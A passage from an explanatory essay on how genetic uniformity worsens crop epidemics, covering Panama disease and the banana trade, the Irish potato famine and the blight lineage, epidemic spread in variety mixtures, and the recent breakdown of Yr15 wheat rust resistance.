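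Ploetz gives a higher total for the Ulúa Valley, with 30,000 hectares lost between 1940 and 1960. The yearly figures, which come from a United Fruit plant pathologist, add up to at least 23,000 hectares, so the two totals are compatible if losses in the worst years were well above 1,600 hectares. Ploetz estimates that the disease had cost about $400 million by 1960, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars, not counting the unemployment and abandoned villages.

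For decades United Fruit's main response to the disease was to clear rainforest, grow bananas there until the disease spoiled the plantation, and then move on. A plantation had typically lasted 15 to 20 years, but as the fungus spread, this fell to less than five, and in many areas to two or less. The company could still increase its exports by planting new land. Its exports were growing in the early 1920s, so any banana shortage then was probably local or brief, although *Accessory genes in tropical race 4 contributed to the recent resurgence* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) blames the disease for the shortage in the 1920s song "Yes! We Have No Bananas".

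New land stayed free of the disease only for a while, because the company helped spread it by bringing in suckers, tools and workers from its old plantations. The disease was real, but critics in Central America suspected that the company was using it as an excuse to acquire more territory.

Managers also spent years treating the wrong cause, because they thought the fungus mainly attacked weak plants on exhausted soil. From the 1920s they invested in drainage, irrigation, fertiliser and channels that spread river silt over the fields. The idea was partly right, since some soils do suppress the disease, probably through their microbes. But the disease reached most of the new, carefully managed plantations almost immediately, and the irrigation and silt seem to have carried the fungus to uninfected ground.

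The most ambitious attempt to stop the fungus was United Fruit's flooding of more than 10,000 hectares in Panama and Honduras between 1945 and 1955. The company kept the land under about a metre of water for months at a time to starve the fungus of oxygen. In 1951 its president told shareholders that this had solved the problem. The flooding killed most of the fungus but an even larger share of the microbes that competed with it, and the fungus quickly returned to the soil. The company stopped flooding new areas after 1955.

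### Why the companies changed so late

United Fruit could have switched much earlier. Sometime between 1920 and 1922 it started a programme to find a replacement for the Gros Michel. Its researchers brought in more than 150 varieties from Africa, Asia and the Pacific and tested them at a secret island nursery. They chose two Cavendish varieties, Valery and Lacatan, which resisted the disease, yielded well and tasted good. Both later became mainstays of world trade, but at the time the company shelved them. The fruit bruised easily and would have to be shipped in boxes, so the company concluded that the two varieties could never make money.

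The objection about boxes was serious. Ploetz shows that Cavendish fruit needs cableways to carry the bunches gently out of the field, sheds where workers cut them into smaller clusters, baths to wash off the sap that stains the skin, a fungicide spray, and boxes. United Fruit had built none of this. It had also spent heavily to persuade Americans to buy the thick-skinned Gros Michel, and it feared that customers and dealers would reject anything else.

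Standard Fruit, a much smaller rival of United Fruit, was the first to switch varieties. It had land only in a limited part of Honduras, so it could not keep moving away from the fungus. It experimented with Cavendish varieties from the 1940s and developed a simple way to box them in the early 1950s. In 1956 it agreed with the Costa Rican government to grow them in Limón, a province United Fruit had abandoned because of the disease. United Fruit's older managers dismissed this success as short-lived, and one manager in Honduras joked that "varieties" was a dirty word at the Boston headquarters. United Fruit's annual profit had fallen from $35 million in 1950 to less than $5 million in 1956, partly because of strikes. The company switched to the Cavendish variety Valery in 1962.

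The first company to change had the least spare land, which probably influenced its decision. Maize seed companies had to react within one winter because the blight had ruined so many fields at once. A slow epidemic like Panama disease gives people more time to respond, but it also makes waiting easier to justify. The disease never forced United Fruit to choose in any particular year. Clearing more forest must usually have looked cheaper than rebuilding the whole business around a fragile fruit, and the company kept clearing it long after the total cost had become enormous.

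The switch to Cavendish bananas also supports the National Research Council's point that uniformity alone does not make a crop vulnerable. Cavendish plantations were as uniform as the Gros Michel ones, and many were planted in the same infested soil, yet they stayed healthy for decades.

### The Gros Michel is not extinct

The Gros Michel disappeared from large-scale export but did not die out, although popular versions of the story often say it did. Farmers still grow it on uninfected land in Central America. It also survives in Southeast Asia, where people call it *kluai hom thong* in Thailand and *pisang ambon* in Malaysia.

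Gros Michel was more likely to survive on small farms than on plantations. Pegg and colleagues cite observations from the Gros Michel years that the disease moved more slowly through small plantings, where land without bananas separated the farms. Small farms were also less likely to have irrigation water that could carry the fungus. In Costa Rica, smallholders kept growing export bananas, some of them on land that United Fruit had abandoned. They grew the same susceptible clone as the company, so their survival depended on how they arranged their fields.

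*Fusarium Wilt of Banana, a Recurring Threat to Global Banana Production* reports that only about 16% of the world's bananas enter international trade. Smallholders grow most of the rest for local markets, in many more varieties than are exported. Race 1 still kills some of those varieties, but they get much less attention because no large company depends on them.

### A new race attacks the Cavendish

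The trade went from depending on one clone, the Gros Michel, to depending on the Cavendish bananas. These are a group of very similar varieties, such as Grand Nain and Williams, all seedless and multiplied by cloning. According to Ordonez and colleagues, they had survived as curiosities in British botanical gardens and in United Fruit's collection in Honduras. They now make up more than 99% of world exports, according to Gutiérrez (2026) in *Chiquita sees banana breakthrough with breedable Cavendish*. They are also about half of all the bananas grown in the world, so an epidemic among them could do more damage than the loss of the Gros Michel did.

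The Cavendish thrived where the Gros Michel had died, but it had been exposed only to the strains of the fungus already in those fields. Growers took its survival to mean that it was highly resistant to Panama disease in general. Hooker's early maize trials in Illinois likewise did not test resistance to race T, which was absent there.

In 1953 a few Cavendish plants in southern Queensland caught the disease, and the fungus from them could infect other Cavendish plants. When more cases appeared in 1976, observers blamed shallow, waterlogged soil. By the early 1980s many plantations there were in serious difficulty. The cause was a form of the fungus now called subtropical race 4, which harms Cavendish plants mainly after cold or some other stress. A more dangerous form, tropical race 4 (TR4), harms them even without such stress. Ordonez and colleagues date its emergence in Taiwan to the late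 1960s, though researchers did not identify TR4 as the cause until 1994. In the early 1990s TR4 devastated new Cavendish plantations in Sumatra and peninsular Malaysia.

Genetic evidence suggests that race 4 did not evolve from race 1 after the Cavendish replaced the Gros Michel. Ma and colleagues compared the genomes of 35 samples of the fungus from around the world at about two million positions where their DNA differed. All the race 4 samples fell into one group, while the race 1 and race 2 samples fell into two others. Some race 1 strains were more closely related to fungi that attack other crops than to race 4. Races are defined by the varieties they attack, so two strains of the same race need not be close relatives.

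Ma and colleagues conclude that race 4 has a separate origin from race 1. Nobody knows exactly which race 1 strains destroyed the Gros Michel, but none of the race 1 strains in their study looks like an ancestor of race 4. Pegg and colleagues think that TR4 evolved alongside bananas in the Indo-Malayan region. If so, TR4 existed before the Cavendish plantations, which gave it a vast area of susceptible plants, as Texas-cytoplasm maize may have done for race T.

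TR4 causes far more disease in Cavendish than race 1 does. When Ma and colleagues inoculated Cavendish plants with each race, race 1 scored 0.15 on their disease index and TR4 scored 3.2. They link the difference partly to a burst of nitric oxide that TR4 produces early in infection, which seems to disable the plant's defences. Deleting either of two genes, both in parts of the genome that vary between strains, also made TR4 less virulent.

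TR4 is itself genetically very uniform. Ordonez and colleagues found that samples from Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan and the Philippines differed from a reference genome at only about 0.01% of positions, which suggests that a single clone of the fungus has spread between continents. TR4 had affected up to about 100,000 hectares by 2015, and it reached Colombia in 2019 and Peru in 2021.

The most serious recent arrival is in Ecuador, the leading exporter. Diario Correo, a local newspaper, dates the country's first case to September 2025. In July 2026, the plant-health agency confirmed a second case in the southern province of El Oro (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*). By late September, the authorities were monitoring both outbreaks and reported 96.75% compliance on the monitored farms (Agualongo Cruz, 2026, *A un año del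 Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*). Because infected plants look healthy for months, there may be more infections than the two known outbreaks. Growers also expect El Niño weather to help the fungus spread (ABC Color, 2026, *Bananeros de Ecuador piden reforzar medidas contra plaga Fusarium*).

Panama was still preparing for TR4 in July 2026. Newsroom Panama's *Fungus That Threatens Banana Plantations* (2026) describes an official rehearsal in Bocas del Toro, the region whose outbreak gave Panama disease its name more than a century ago.

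*Optimization of a CRISPR-Cas9 in vitro protocol for targeting the SIX9 gene* projects that TR4 will affect about 17% of the world's banana land by 2040, at a cost of more than $10 billion. That forecast depends heavily on how well quarantine works. The paper also reports that TR4 can attack about 60% of banana varieties, so planting a wider mix of existing varieties would give only partial protection.

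### The search for another replacement

In the 1960s the companies could switch to a resistant banana already in their collections, but they have found no equivalent for TR4. Pegg and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no commercially acceptable variety resisted it. Growers in Taiwan use Cavendish variants that arose by mutation in tissue culture, but these are only partly resistant. Farmers take one or two crops from them and then flood the field or plant rice.

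Genetic modification has come closest to a direct replacement. Researchers in Australia put a resistance gene from a wild banana into the Cavendish, and *Transgenic Cavendish bananas with resistance to Fusarium wilt tropical race 4* reports that one modified line stayed free of the disease for three years in heavily infested soil. In February 2024 Australian regulators approved a banana from this programme, QCAV-4, for growing and eating. Its developers describe it as a safety net in case TR4 spreads further through the country's plantations. *Host suppression of the novel virulent effector FocSP1 improves banana resistance* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which the banana plant suppresses one of the proteins that the fungus uses to cause disease.

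Conventional breeding may also become easier. In October 2026 Chiquita, the company that United Fruit became, announced a fertile Cavendish developed in a joint programme with the Dutch biotechnology firm KeyGene. Life.ru's *Учёные нашли способ спасти бананы от опасной болезни* (2026) explains that breeders could cross it with disease-resistant bananas. They must still find offspring that combine resistance with the taste, yield and shelf life that exporters want. Growers would then multiply the best plant by cloning. The trade will again depend on a single clone unless breeders release several such plants with different sources of resistance and exporters accept the cost of handling them all.

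## Did uniform potatoes cause the Irish famine?

About a million people died in the Irish famine, which began in 1845 when a disease new to Europe reached the country's potatoes. Popular accounts often blame the uniformity of the crop, an explanation that is about half right. *In Time and Place*, for instance, describes Irish potato farming as a monoculture in which "only a single potato variety was grown: the Lumper", so any disease able to infect one plant could infect them all. Shared susceptibility accounts for most of the crop loss, but other varieties were susceptible too. Belgian farmers lost nearly nine-tenths of their potatoes in 1845, but far fewer people died there.

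### Was the Lumper the only potato?

The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda's *The Lumper Potato and the Famine* traces the Lumper to Scotland, from which it reached Ireland in the first decade of the nineteenth century. At the time, Irish farmers grew dozens of varieties, and one writer claimed in 1812 that each county had its own favourite. The Lumper spread quickly because it yielded more, tolerated poor soil and rarely failed. Ó Gráda argues that people first introduced it for its sturdiness as well as its yield, while most historians think that the labourers who switched to it gave up security for bigger crops. Like Texas-cytoplasm maize, the Lumper had a good record until a new pathogen arrived.

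The Lumper was also watery and dull. Ó Gráda estimates from tests done in the 1830s that it was 21% dry matter, compared with 24% for the Cup and 28% for the Apple, the variety people liked best. Those who could afford Apples ate them. When the English radical William Cobbett visited Waterford in 1834, he heard that farmers who hired labourers to dig Apples did not let them taste any, and sent them to another field to dig Lumpers for their dinner.

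Nobody recorded how much of the crop was Lumpers. Bourke (1960), in *The extent of the potato crop in Ireland*, notes that official returns of crop acreage began only in 1847, after two seasons of blight had made them useless as a guide to earlier years. Ó Gráda therefore relies on indirect evidence. More than 1,500 witnesses answered a government questionnaire on poverty in 1835–36, and 21 of them complained about the quality of the potatoes that people ate. Nine of those complaints came from Galway and Mayo, in the western province of Connaught, and a witness in Tipperary complained of "Connaught lumpers". Potatoes were probably more uniform in the west than in the rest of the country, and the west was also among the regions where the famine later killed the most people.

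A century after the famine, folklore collectors wrote down the names of many other potatoes that people believed their ancestors had grown, including Pink Eyes, Weavers and Millers' Thumbs. This is weak evidence, since some of the varieties probably came later and one potato could have several names. Ó Gráda concludes that the Lumper was dominant by the 1840s, but that the common belief in almost exclusive reliance on it "must be qualified". According to the gardening site Webgrower, he estimated that the Lumper and the Cup together made up most of the crop.

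All the other varieties that farmers commonly planted also succumbed to the blight, though perhaps not to the same degree. Teagasc (2020), Ireland's agricultural research agency, calls the Lumper "especially susceptible", and the farming magazine Top Crop Manager reports that it suffered most at the start of the outbreak, but neither gives a measurement. If Ireland had grown Apples and Cups instead of Lumpers, it might have saved somewhat more of its crop in 1845, but there is little reason to think that it would have escaped.

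### Crop losses across Europe

The blight organism, *Phytophthora infestans*, is the fungus-like pathogen from the first section. It spreads through the air as spores and travels long distances inside infected tubers. Many researchers think it originated in the Mexican highlands, but Coomber, Saville and colleagues (2025), in *A pangenome analysis reveals the center of origin and evolutionary history*, argue for the Andes. They compared 69 genomes of the species and its relatives, and found that it had separated most recently from two South American species. In either case, Europeans had grown potatoes for about three centuries before it reached Europe.

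The disease appeared around New York and Philadelphia in 1843. It reached the Courtrai area of Belgium in June 1845 and had spread across Ireland by mid-September. *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*, by Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda, collects estimates of the damage from historians of each region. The table shows some of these estimates, with the rise in deaths in the worst year.

| | Share of arable land under potatoes | Potatoes eaten per head per day | Fall in potato yield, 1845 | Fall in potato yield, 1846 | Fall in rye / wheat yield, 1846 | Deaths in 1847 compared with normal |
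|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 14% | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% | 50% / 10% | up 30% |
| Netherlands | 11% | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% | 47% / 6% | up 32% |
| Prussia | 11% | 1.0–1.1 kg | no figure | 47% | 43% (rye) | up about 40% |
| France | about 6% | 0.5 kg | 20% | 19% | 20% / 25% | up 4–5% |
| Scottish Highlands | no figure | high | no figure | about 80% | no figure | limited rise |
| Ireland | about 32% | 2.1 kg | about 30% | about 88% | about 33% (grain) | more than tripled |

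These are estimates, and other historians' figures differ a little. For example, one estimate of the Irish potato loss in 1846 is 75%. The differences between countries are much larger than the differences between estimates.

In 1845 Belgium lost almost three times as large a share of its potatoes as Ireland did. Irish potatoes were no more resistant than Belgian ones, and Ronsijn and Vanhaute (2022), in *Between two worlds*, attribute Ireland's smaller loss mainly to the blight arriving there some weeks later. The following year, Irish farmers lost 88% of the normal yield, while the Belgian loss halved. The mix of varieties cannot have changed enough in one winter to explain such swings, so the timing of the infection and the weather must have mattered a great deal. The Scottish Highlands, which are as wet as the west of Ireland, lost about as much as Ireland in 1846. But they are a less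 useful comparison for judging the Lumper, because that variety came from Scotland and Highlanders may have been growing it too.

The European figures show that potato crops other than Lumpers could also fail, but they do not rule out a role for genetics. The blight ruined different varieties from Flanders to Mayo, which suggests that they all lacked an effective defence, just as American chestnuts, though genetically varied, lacked one against chestnut blight.

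### What dried leaves reveal about the blight

Botanists in the 1840s dried some blighted potato leaves and stored them in plant collections, or herbaria, where they still contain DNA from both the potato and the pathogen. Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013), in *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, sequenced the pathogen's DNA from 11 herbarium samples collected in Europe and North America between 1845 and 1896. All of it came from one clonal lineage, which they named HERB-1. On average, two samples differed at only 0.2 positions in the whole mitochondrial genome.

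Another team had studied samples from 1845 and 1889 and argued that several lineages had reached Europe. Yoshida, Burbano and colleagues (2014), in *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes*, combined the two teams' data and found that the old samples differed from each other less than two modern samples of a single lineage do. Michael Martin, who had led the other team, later helped confirm that one lineage caused the early outbreaks on both sides of the Atlantic. Saville, Martin and Ristaino (2016), in *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage*, identified it by 12 short, repetitive stretches of DNA from the cell nucleus and named it FAM-1. FAM-1 and HERB-1 refer to the same famine lineage, but HERB-1 is also the name of its mitochondrial type, which occurs in a related species as well.

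FAM-1 spread around the world. *Global historic pandemics caused by the FAM-1 genotype of Phytophthora infestans* (Saville and Ristaino, 2021) reports it in about 73% of 137 herbarium specimens, from six continents. The most recent FAM-1 specimen came from Malaysia in 1987, though another lineage, US-1, had replaced FAM-1 almost everywhere by the end of the 1950s. The 101 FAM-1 specimens had 85 slightly different genetic profiles, so members of the lineage were close relatives rather than exact copies.

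In their 2014 paper, Yoshida and colleagues think this lineage, HERB-1, was not unusually virulent, and they blame the extreme susceptibility of the potatoes. HERB-1 carried several effectors, the proteins the pathogen uses to colonise a plant, in forms that the resistance genes in modern potatoes can detect, so it would probably fail to infect most modern varieties. Breeders took the first of these genes from a wild Mexican potato, *Solanum demissum*, and began putting them into cultivated potatoes only in the early twentieth century, so Irish farmers in 1845 had no varieties with these genes to plant.

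### What the same leaves reveal about the potatoes

Coomber, Saville and Ristaino, in *Evolution of Phytophthora infestans on its potato host* (2024), studied the potato and the pathogen together in 29 specimens from 1845 to 1954. Old DNA is broken and mixed with the DNA of other microbes, so they used short synthetic strands as bait to pull out the potato's resistance genes and the pathogen's effector genes. None of the plants had a complete copy of R1, the first resistance gene that breeders later used. A second gene, R2, was cut short in every plant except one, which grew in Ireland in 1847. That plant may have made a working R2 protein, but it still had blight.

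The potatoes were not genetically identical. Coomber and colleagues found more variation in the genes they examined than earlier accounts of famine-era potatoes had led them to expect. This is a useful correction to the popular story, but it doesn't establish how uniform Irish fields were, because only five of the specimens date from 1845 to 1852 and only two of those came from Ireland. The study supports the narrower conclusion that potatoes could differ from each other in many ways and still lack the genes that would have stopped the blight.

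The pathogen's own uniformity could have been a weakness, because a single effective resistance gene might have stopped the whole lineage. In 2013 Yoshida and colleagues expected the gene R1 to work against the famine lineage, but Coomber and colleagues found that every pathogen sample carried a form of the matching effector protein that R1 does not detect, decades before any breeder used the gene. The lineage may have encountered R1 earlier in wild potatoes. Two other genes, R2 and R3a, should have worked against the famine-era samples. These are predictions from DNA sequences, since nobody has a living sample from the 1840s to test.

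Even the right gene would probably have protected potatoes for only some years. The pathogen's set of effector genes changed little until the late 1930s, when breeding for blight resistance became more organised and the set began to grow and vary. US-1 had three sets of chromosomes to FAM-1's two, which allowed US-1 more variation. In 1932 the British potato breeder Redcliffe Salaman saw blight on seedlings he had considered immune, and a worse attack in 1936 led him to suspect a new form of the pathogen. R3a later failed too. *Expression of a modified Avr3a gene* reports that modern lineages carry only the form of the matching effector that R3a cannot detect.

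Farmers kept growing potatoes through most of this time with only partial protection. According to Teagasc, the Scottish variety Champion, which had some resistance, dominated the Irish crop in the late nineteenth century, and growers also used sprays based on copper sulphate. Breeders now try to combine several resistance genes in one variety, so that the pathogen must change in several ways to overcome it. Each round of conventional breeding takes more than a decade. The Lumper has also returned on a small scale. *Meet the Lumper* (Zuckerman, 2013) describes a grower in Northern Ireland who revived it and sold it through a supermarket chain.

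### Losing a crop and lacking a substitute

Multiplying each region's potato consumption by its yield loss gives a rough estimate of how much food people lost. The average Belgian and the average Dutch person each lost about half a kilogram of potatoes a day in 1845, and the average Prussian lost about the same in 1846. The Irish lost about 0.6 kilograms a day in 1845, more than the Belgians even though the blight took a much smaller share of their crop, and about 1.8 kilograms a day in 1846. These estimates assume that people, livestock and seed stocks shared the loss in proportion, and they don't show the difference between rich and poor. Irish labourers and their families, about two-fifths of the population, ate about one and a half times the national average amount of potatoes.

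The blight caused hardship in Belgium in 1845, but most people still had bread. Vanhaute and colleagues judge that most of the continent could overcome the loss of one year's potatoes fairly easily. The crisis came after the 1846 harvest, when Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia lost 40 to 50% of their rye as well as about half their potatoes. *The Continental Famine* describes potatoes and rye as the main foods of the rural poor in these countries. Farmers grow rye from seed, and potato blight does not attack it. The extra deaths of 1847 therefore followed the failure of two crops that shared no genetic weakness.

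Belgium had about 40,000 to 50,000 extra deaths between 1846 and 1848, or roughly 1% of its people. Prussia had about 42,000. The usual estimate for Ireland is one million, or one person in eight. *The Continental Famine* puts Ireland's toll at about 600,000, which would still be a much larger share of the population than in Belgium. Most of the dead in Ireland died of typhus, dysentery and other diseases that spread among hungry people, rather than of starvation itself.

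Deaths in Ireland began to rise steeply only in the autumn of 1846, after the second failure. People had got through the loss of nearly a third of the crop in 1845, but not the loss of almost all of it a year later. American farmers could draw on reserves in 1970, but the Irish could not, because potatoes do not keep from one year to the next. The 1846 harvest was so small that it barely provided seed for the following spring. Yields per acre were normal in 1847, but farmers had planted few acres. Blight returned in 1848 and took more than a third of the crop.

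### Land, poverty and relief

The historians L. A. Clarkson and E. Margaret Crawford, writing in History Ireland, explain how some three million people came to depend on one food. Landlords let their land to middlemen and farmers, who let tiny plots to labourers. The farmers used much of their own land to grow wheat, oats and barley, and exported a good deal of it. They often paid labourers with the use of a potato patch instead of money. A small patch could feed a family, who fattened a pig on the surplus and sold it to pay the rent. The labourers depended on potatoes mostly because they were poor, and they would have been about as dependent if they had grown five varieties instead of one.

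When the potatoes failed, the labourers lost both their food and their pigs. Other food existed, but they had no money to buy it. Clarkson and Crawford, using the economist Amartya Sen's term, say the poor lacked "entitlements" to it. Historians disagree about how much a better distribution of food could have helped. Ireland's total calorie supply fell by almost a quarter during the famine, even though merchants imported American maize and exported less grain. The historian Peter Solar argues that the gap was too large to fill. Others reply that keeping more of the exported food in Ireland could have saved many lives. Both may be right, because the average fall of a quarter included a nearly total loss for people who ate almost nothing but potatoes.

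The British government spent £9.5 million on relief, which Clarkson and Crawford call "a measly amount". It was reluctant to interfere with the market and relied at first on public works, where the poor could earn money for food. In March 1847, when food prices were near their peak, a journalist met a man earning ten pence a day whose wife and children were "skeletons all of them". Soup kitchens fed people that spring and early summer, but from the autumn the government left relief to overcrowded workhouses and private charity.

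National policy does not fully explain the pattern of deaths in Europe. Ronsijn and Vanhaute list Belgium and Prussia among the countries whose governments intervened, by funding local communities or changing trade rules, and the Netherlands among those that did little. Yet deaths rose by about the same proportion in Belgium and the Netherlands, though a malaria epidemic on the Dutch coast complicates the comparison. Ronsijn and Vanhaute put more weight on local relief, which had largely broken down in Ireland because many of the local elite had little interest in maintaining it.

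The Scottish Highlands are the closest test of what dependence on potatoes and crop loss do by themselves. Highlanders ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish, lost about 80% of the crop in 1846, and lived under the same government. Yet deaths rose only slightly, and only from late 1846 to early 1847. Vanhaute and colleagues cite two explanations: heavy emigration before 1845 had left the region less crowded, and hungry people could find work in the industrial Lowlands and buy other food with their wages.

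### Would more varieties have prevented the famine?

If Irish farmers had planted equal areas of the Lumper, the Apple, the Cup and a dozen other varieties, the blight might have spread a little more slowly and some fields might have yielded more. But all the common varieties were susceptible, and the weather and the timing of the infection would have been the same. A loss near the 80% suffered in the Highlands in 1846 would still have left the labourers with almost nothing to eat.

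A mixture would have done much better only if it included resistant plants, and Europe had some. Before 1840, people had raised many new types of potato from true seed, which produces genetically varied offspring. *Durable resistance to late blight (Phytophthora infestans) in old potato cultivars* reports that the blight eliminated a large part of this stock, but that some of it survived the epidemic of 1845–46. Growers then selected the survivors' descendants for resistance through the rest of the century. This diversity helped potato farming recover, but the recovery took decades and came much too late for people who were hungry in 1847.

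Suppose instead that Ireland had still grown Lumpers, but that the labourers had eaten as few potatoes as the Belgians and had been able to afford oats or bread for the rest of their diet. With an 88% loss, each person would have lost about half a kilogram of potatoes a day. Grain harvests were poor in 1846 too, so there would have been hardship and probably many deaths, but the deaths are unlikely to have reached one person in eight. Shared susceptibility explains why the blight could destroy nearly the whole potato crop, but the number of deaths depended much more on whether there was other food and whether people had the means to get it. Likewise, a firm that relies on AI agents needs to know what else could do their work.

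Ireland had suffered a comparable disaster before, without the Lumper or the blight. A severe frost in the winter of 1739–40 ruined the potatoes, and the grain harvests were also poor. Clarkson and Crawford report that as many as 480,000 people may have died in the next two years, which would be a larger share of the population than in the 1840s.

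## How does uniformity make an epidemic worse?

Uniformity can make an epidemic worse in three ways. A pathogen spreads faster when more of the plants around it are susceptible, a widely planted resistance gene favours any race of the pathogen that can overcome it, and a country with only one variety can lose its whole crop at once. Each of these depends on the plants being susceptible to the same pathogen, as the potatoes of the 1840s were even though they were genetically varied.

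### Spread from plant to plant

The reproduction number is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. R0 is its value at the start of an epidemic in a population where every member is susceptible. Suppose a fungus has an R0 of 5 and its spores land on plants at random. If only a share p of the plants is susceptible, spores that land on the others cause no infection, and the reproduction number falls to R0 × p, or 5p. The difference in new infections between this population and a fully susceptible one compounds with each generation of the fungus.

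| Share of plants susceptible (p) | Reproduction number | New infections in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3,125 |
| 90% | 4.5 | about 1,845 |
| 45% | 2.25 | about 58 |
| 30% | 1.5 | about 8 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5 | almost none |

If the share of susceptible plants falls from 90% to 30%, each infection causes a third as many new ones, so the fifth generation of infections is 243 (3⁵) times smaller. At the pace of the 1970 maize fungus, five generations would take less than two months.

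When fewer than 20% of the plants are susceptible, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average, and the disease dies out. In general, an epidemic cannot grow if the resistant share is above (R0 − 1)/R0, which is 80% in this example. Public health officials use the same calculation to decide how many people to vaccinate.

The calculation assumes that resistant plants are completely immune, that there is only one race of the pathogen, and that plenty of susceptible plants are still uninfected. The last assumption holds only early in an epidemic, because the fungus eventually runs out of susceptible plants to infect. The R0 of 5 is an example, and the true figure changes with the weather.

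In 1969, K. J. Leonard derived a rule that the rate at which disease increases in a mixture of a resistant and a susceptible variety depends on the logarithm of the susceptible share. The plant pathologist C. C. Mundt describes this rule in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (edited by Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001). The formula above implies this kind of rule, because multiplying by p in every generation is the same as adding log p to the growth rate. Field experiments on several leaf diseases of cereals have confirmed the relationship.

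Many spores fall close to the plant that released them rather than landing at random. Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*, add this to the model by assuming that a share φ of the spores lands on plants of the type they came from and the rest land at random. The reproduction number is then R0 × [φ + (1 − φ)p]. With an R0 of 5 and a φ of 10%, the resistant share needed to stop the epidemic rises from 80% to 89%. With a φ of 20% or more, no mixture can stop it, because the spores that stay among susceptible plants are enough to keep the disease going. A country can therefore grow many varieties and get little protection if each fills its own large block of land.

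The number of arriving spores also matters. In the same model, with random landing, one arriving spore starts an epidemic with probability p − 1/R0. That is 70% when nine-tenths of the plants are susceptible and 10% when three-tenths are. If ten spores arrive separately, the 10% chance rises to 65%. When spores keep blowing in, reducing the susceptible share without getting it below the threshold mostly delays an epidemic.

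A mixture can help even when none of its varieties is resistant to every race. *How to develop smarter host mixtures to control plant disease?* (2014) models varieties that each have their own specialised strain of the pathogen. In the model, a mixture of two varieties has less disease than either grown alone, and adding more varieties reduces disease further. For example, suppose six varieties each fill a sixth of a field, and each race can attack only one of them. By the threshold calculation, a race with an R0 of 5 then has a reproduction number of 5/6 and dies out. This protection fails if one race can attack several of the varieties.

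Results for the disease of 1970 are less encouraging. For *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology*, Sumner and Littrell planted plots in Georgia with blends of Texas-cytoplasm and normal maize, and infected some of the Texas plants with race T. Yield loss was directly proportional to the percentage of Texas plants and also varied with distance from the infected plants.

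If that proportion was exact, a Texas plant lost as much yield in a blend as it did among other Texas plants, so its normal neighbours did not protect it. The spread calculation, however, implies that losses should fall faster than the susceptible share. Perhaps enough spores came from the infected plants, or from outside the plots, to reach every Texas plant directly. The Georgia result suggests that the blends midwestern farmers planted in 1971 limited how much each farmer could lose, but it gives little reason to think they slowed the blight.

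### Selection for a race that defeats the crop

A single mutation in the pathogen can be enough to escape a resistance gene, as in flax rust. The mutant gains little if the gene protects only a few fields, but if the gene protects half a country, the mutant can infect all that wheat or rice without competition from other races. Farmers adopt a variety with a new resistance gene, a race that escapes the gene multiplies, and the variety fails. Plant breeders call this cycle "boom and bust".

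European wheat growers are going through a bust now. Yellow rust is a wind-borne fungus that attacks wheat. For over three decades, Yr15, a gene from a wild relative of wheat, gave nearly complete protection against it. *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust* reports that in late winter and early spring of 2025, observers in north-east England saw heavy infections on wheat varieties that had been highly resistant. Researchers tested three samples of the fungus on 18 lines of wheat with known resistance genes, and all three could infect plants with Yr15. Genetic sequencing of two samples indicated that the new race had probably evolved from a lineage already in the country.

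The damage was large because so much wheat depended on the same gene. John Innes Centre's *Rapid response launched to tackle new yellow rust strains threatening UK wheat* reports that more than half of the UK's wheat acreage is vulnerable, including the three best-selling varieties, which make up a third of the market. Global Rust Reference Center's *Onwards spread of Yr15-virulence in Europe in 2026* (2026) lists 13 countries where observers have seen the race, though laboratories were still checking the samples from that season's field sites.

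These varieties have different names and pedigrees, and many of their genes differ, but they failed together because they all relied on the same resistance gene, Yr15. The National Research Council called this reliance on a single source of resistance the crux of the problem.

Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties* (2026) attributes the breakdown of the Yr15 resistance gene to the large area planted with it. This is plausible, but Yr15 lasted a long time for a single resistance gene, and nobody can test whether it would have lasted longer if farmers had planted less of it over the past thirty years. More clearly, the large area made the failure more damaging. The article also quotes Nick Bird of the seed company KWS, who points out that a strong resistance gene can hide the activity of a plant's other genes. While Yr15 worked, breeders could not easily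 see how well a variety would resist rust without it. They will need years to replace the gene, because a new variety takes about ten years to develop.

A large resistant area also makes an escape mutation less likely to arise, because the fungus cannot multiply on protected plants and so produces fewer spores that could mutate. Chabas and colleagues model this effect together with the advantage that an escape mutation gains from resistant hosts. They find that escape is most likely to start an epidemic at an intermediate level of resistance, usually near the resistant share that would just have stopped the original pathogen. An escape mutation brings little advantage when few hosts are resistant, and the original pathogen usually dies out before it mutates when nearly all of them are.

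The researchers tested the idea on bacteria and a virus that infects them. They used eight strains of resistant bacteria, each of which recognised a different part of the virus's DNA. They mixed each strain with susceptible bacteria, varying the resistant share from 0 to 100%, then set up 96 populations of every mixture and added about 300 virus particles to each population. After a day, viruses that had escaped the resistance were most common in the populations with an intermediate share of resistant bacteria.

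In another experiment, half of the bacteria were resistant, and that half was divided among one, two, four or eight strains. The virus always multiplied, since the other half was susceptible, but it evolved to overcome resistance much less often as the number of strains increased. A mutation that overcomes one strain's resistance lets the virus infect the rest of the population if there is only one resistant strain, but only an additional sixteenth if there are eight.

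The same reasoning should apply to crops, but a mixture may eventually select for a race of the pathogen that can defeat all of its resistance genes. This seems to have happened with rice in northern Japan. Breeders there produced several lines of a popular variety, Sasanishiki, that were nearly identical except for their resistance to rice blast, a fungal disease. Farmers grew a mixture of three lines. S. Koizumi, in the volume by Mew and colleagues, reports that two years after the release, researchers found a race that could attack all three. Breeders added a line with a different resistance gene in 1997, and a race that could attack it turned up in 1998.

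Blast did little damage to these mixtures, partly because the new races were rare and partly because of fungicide and weather unfavourable to the disease. Mundt reviewed other crops and found no sign of rapid selection for such races, but the field observations were limited. Neither models nor experiments had settled how serious the danger is.

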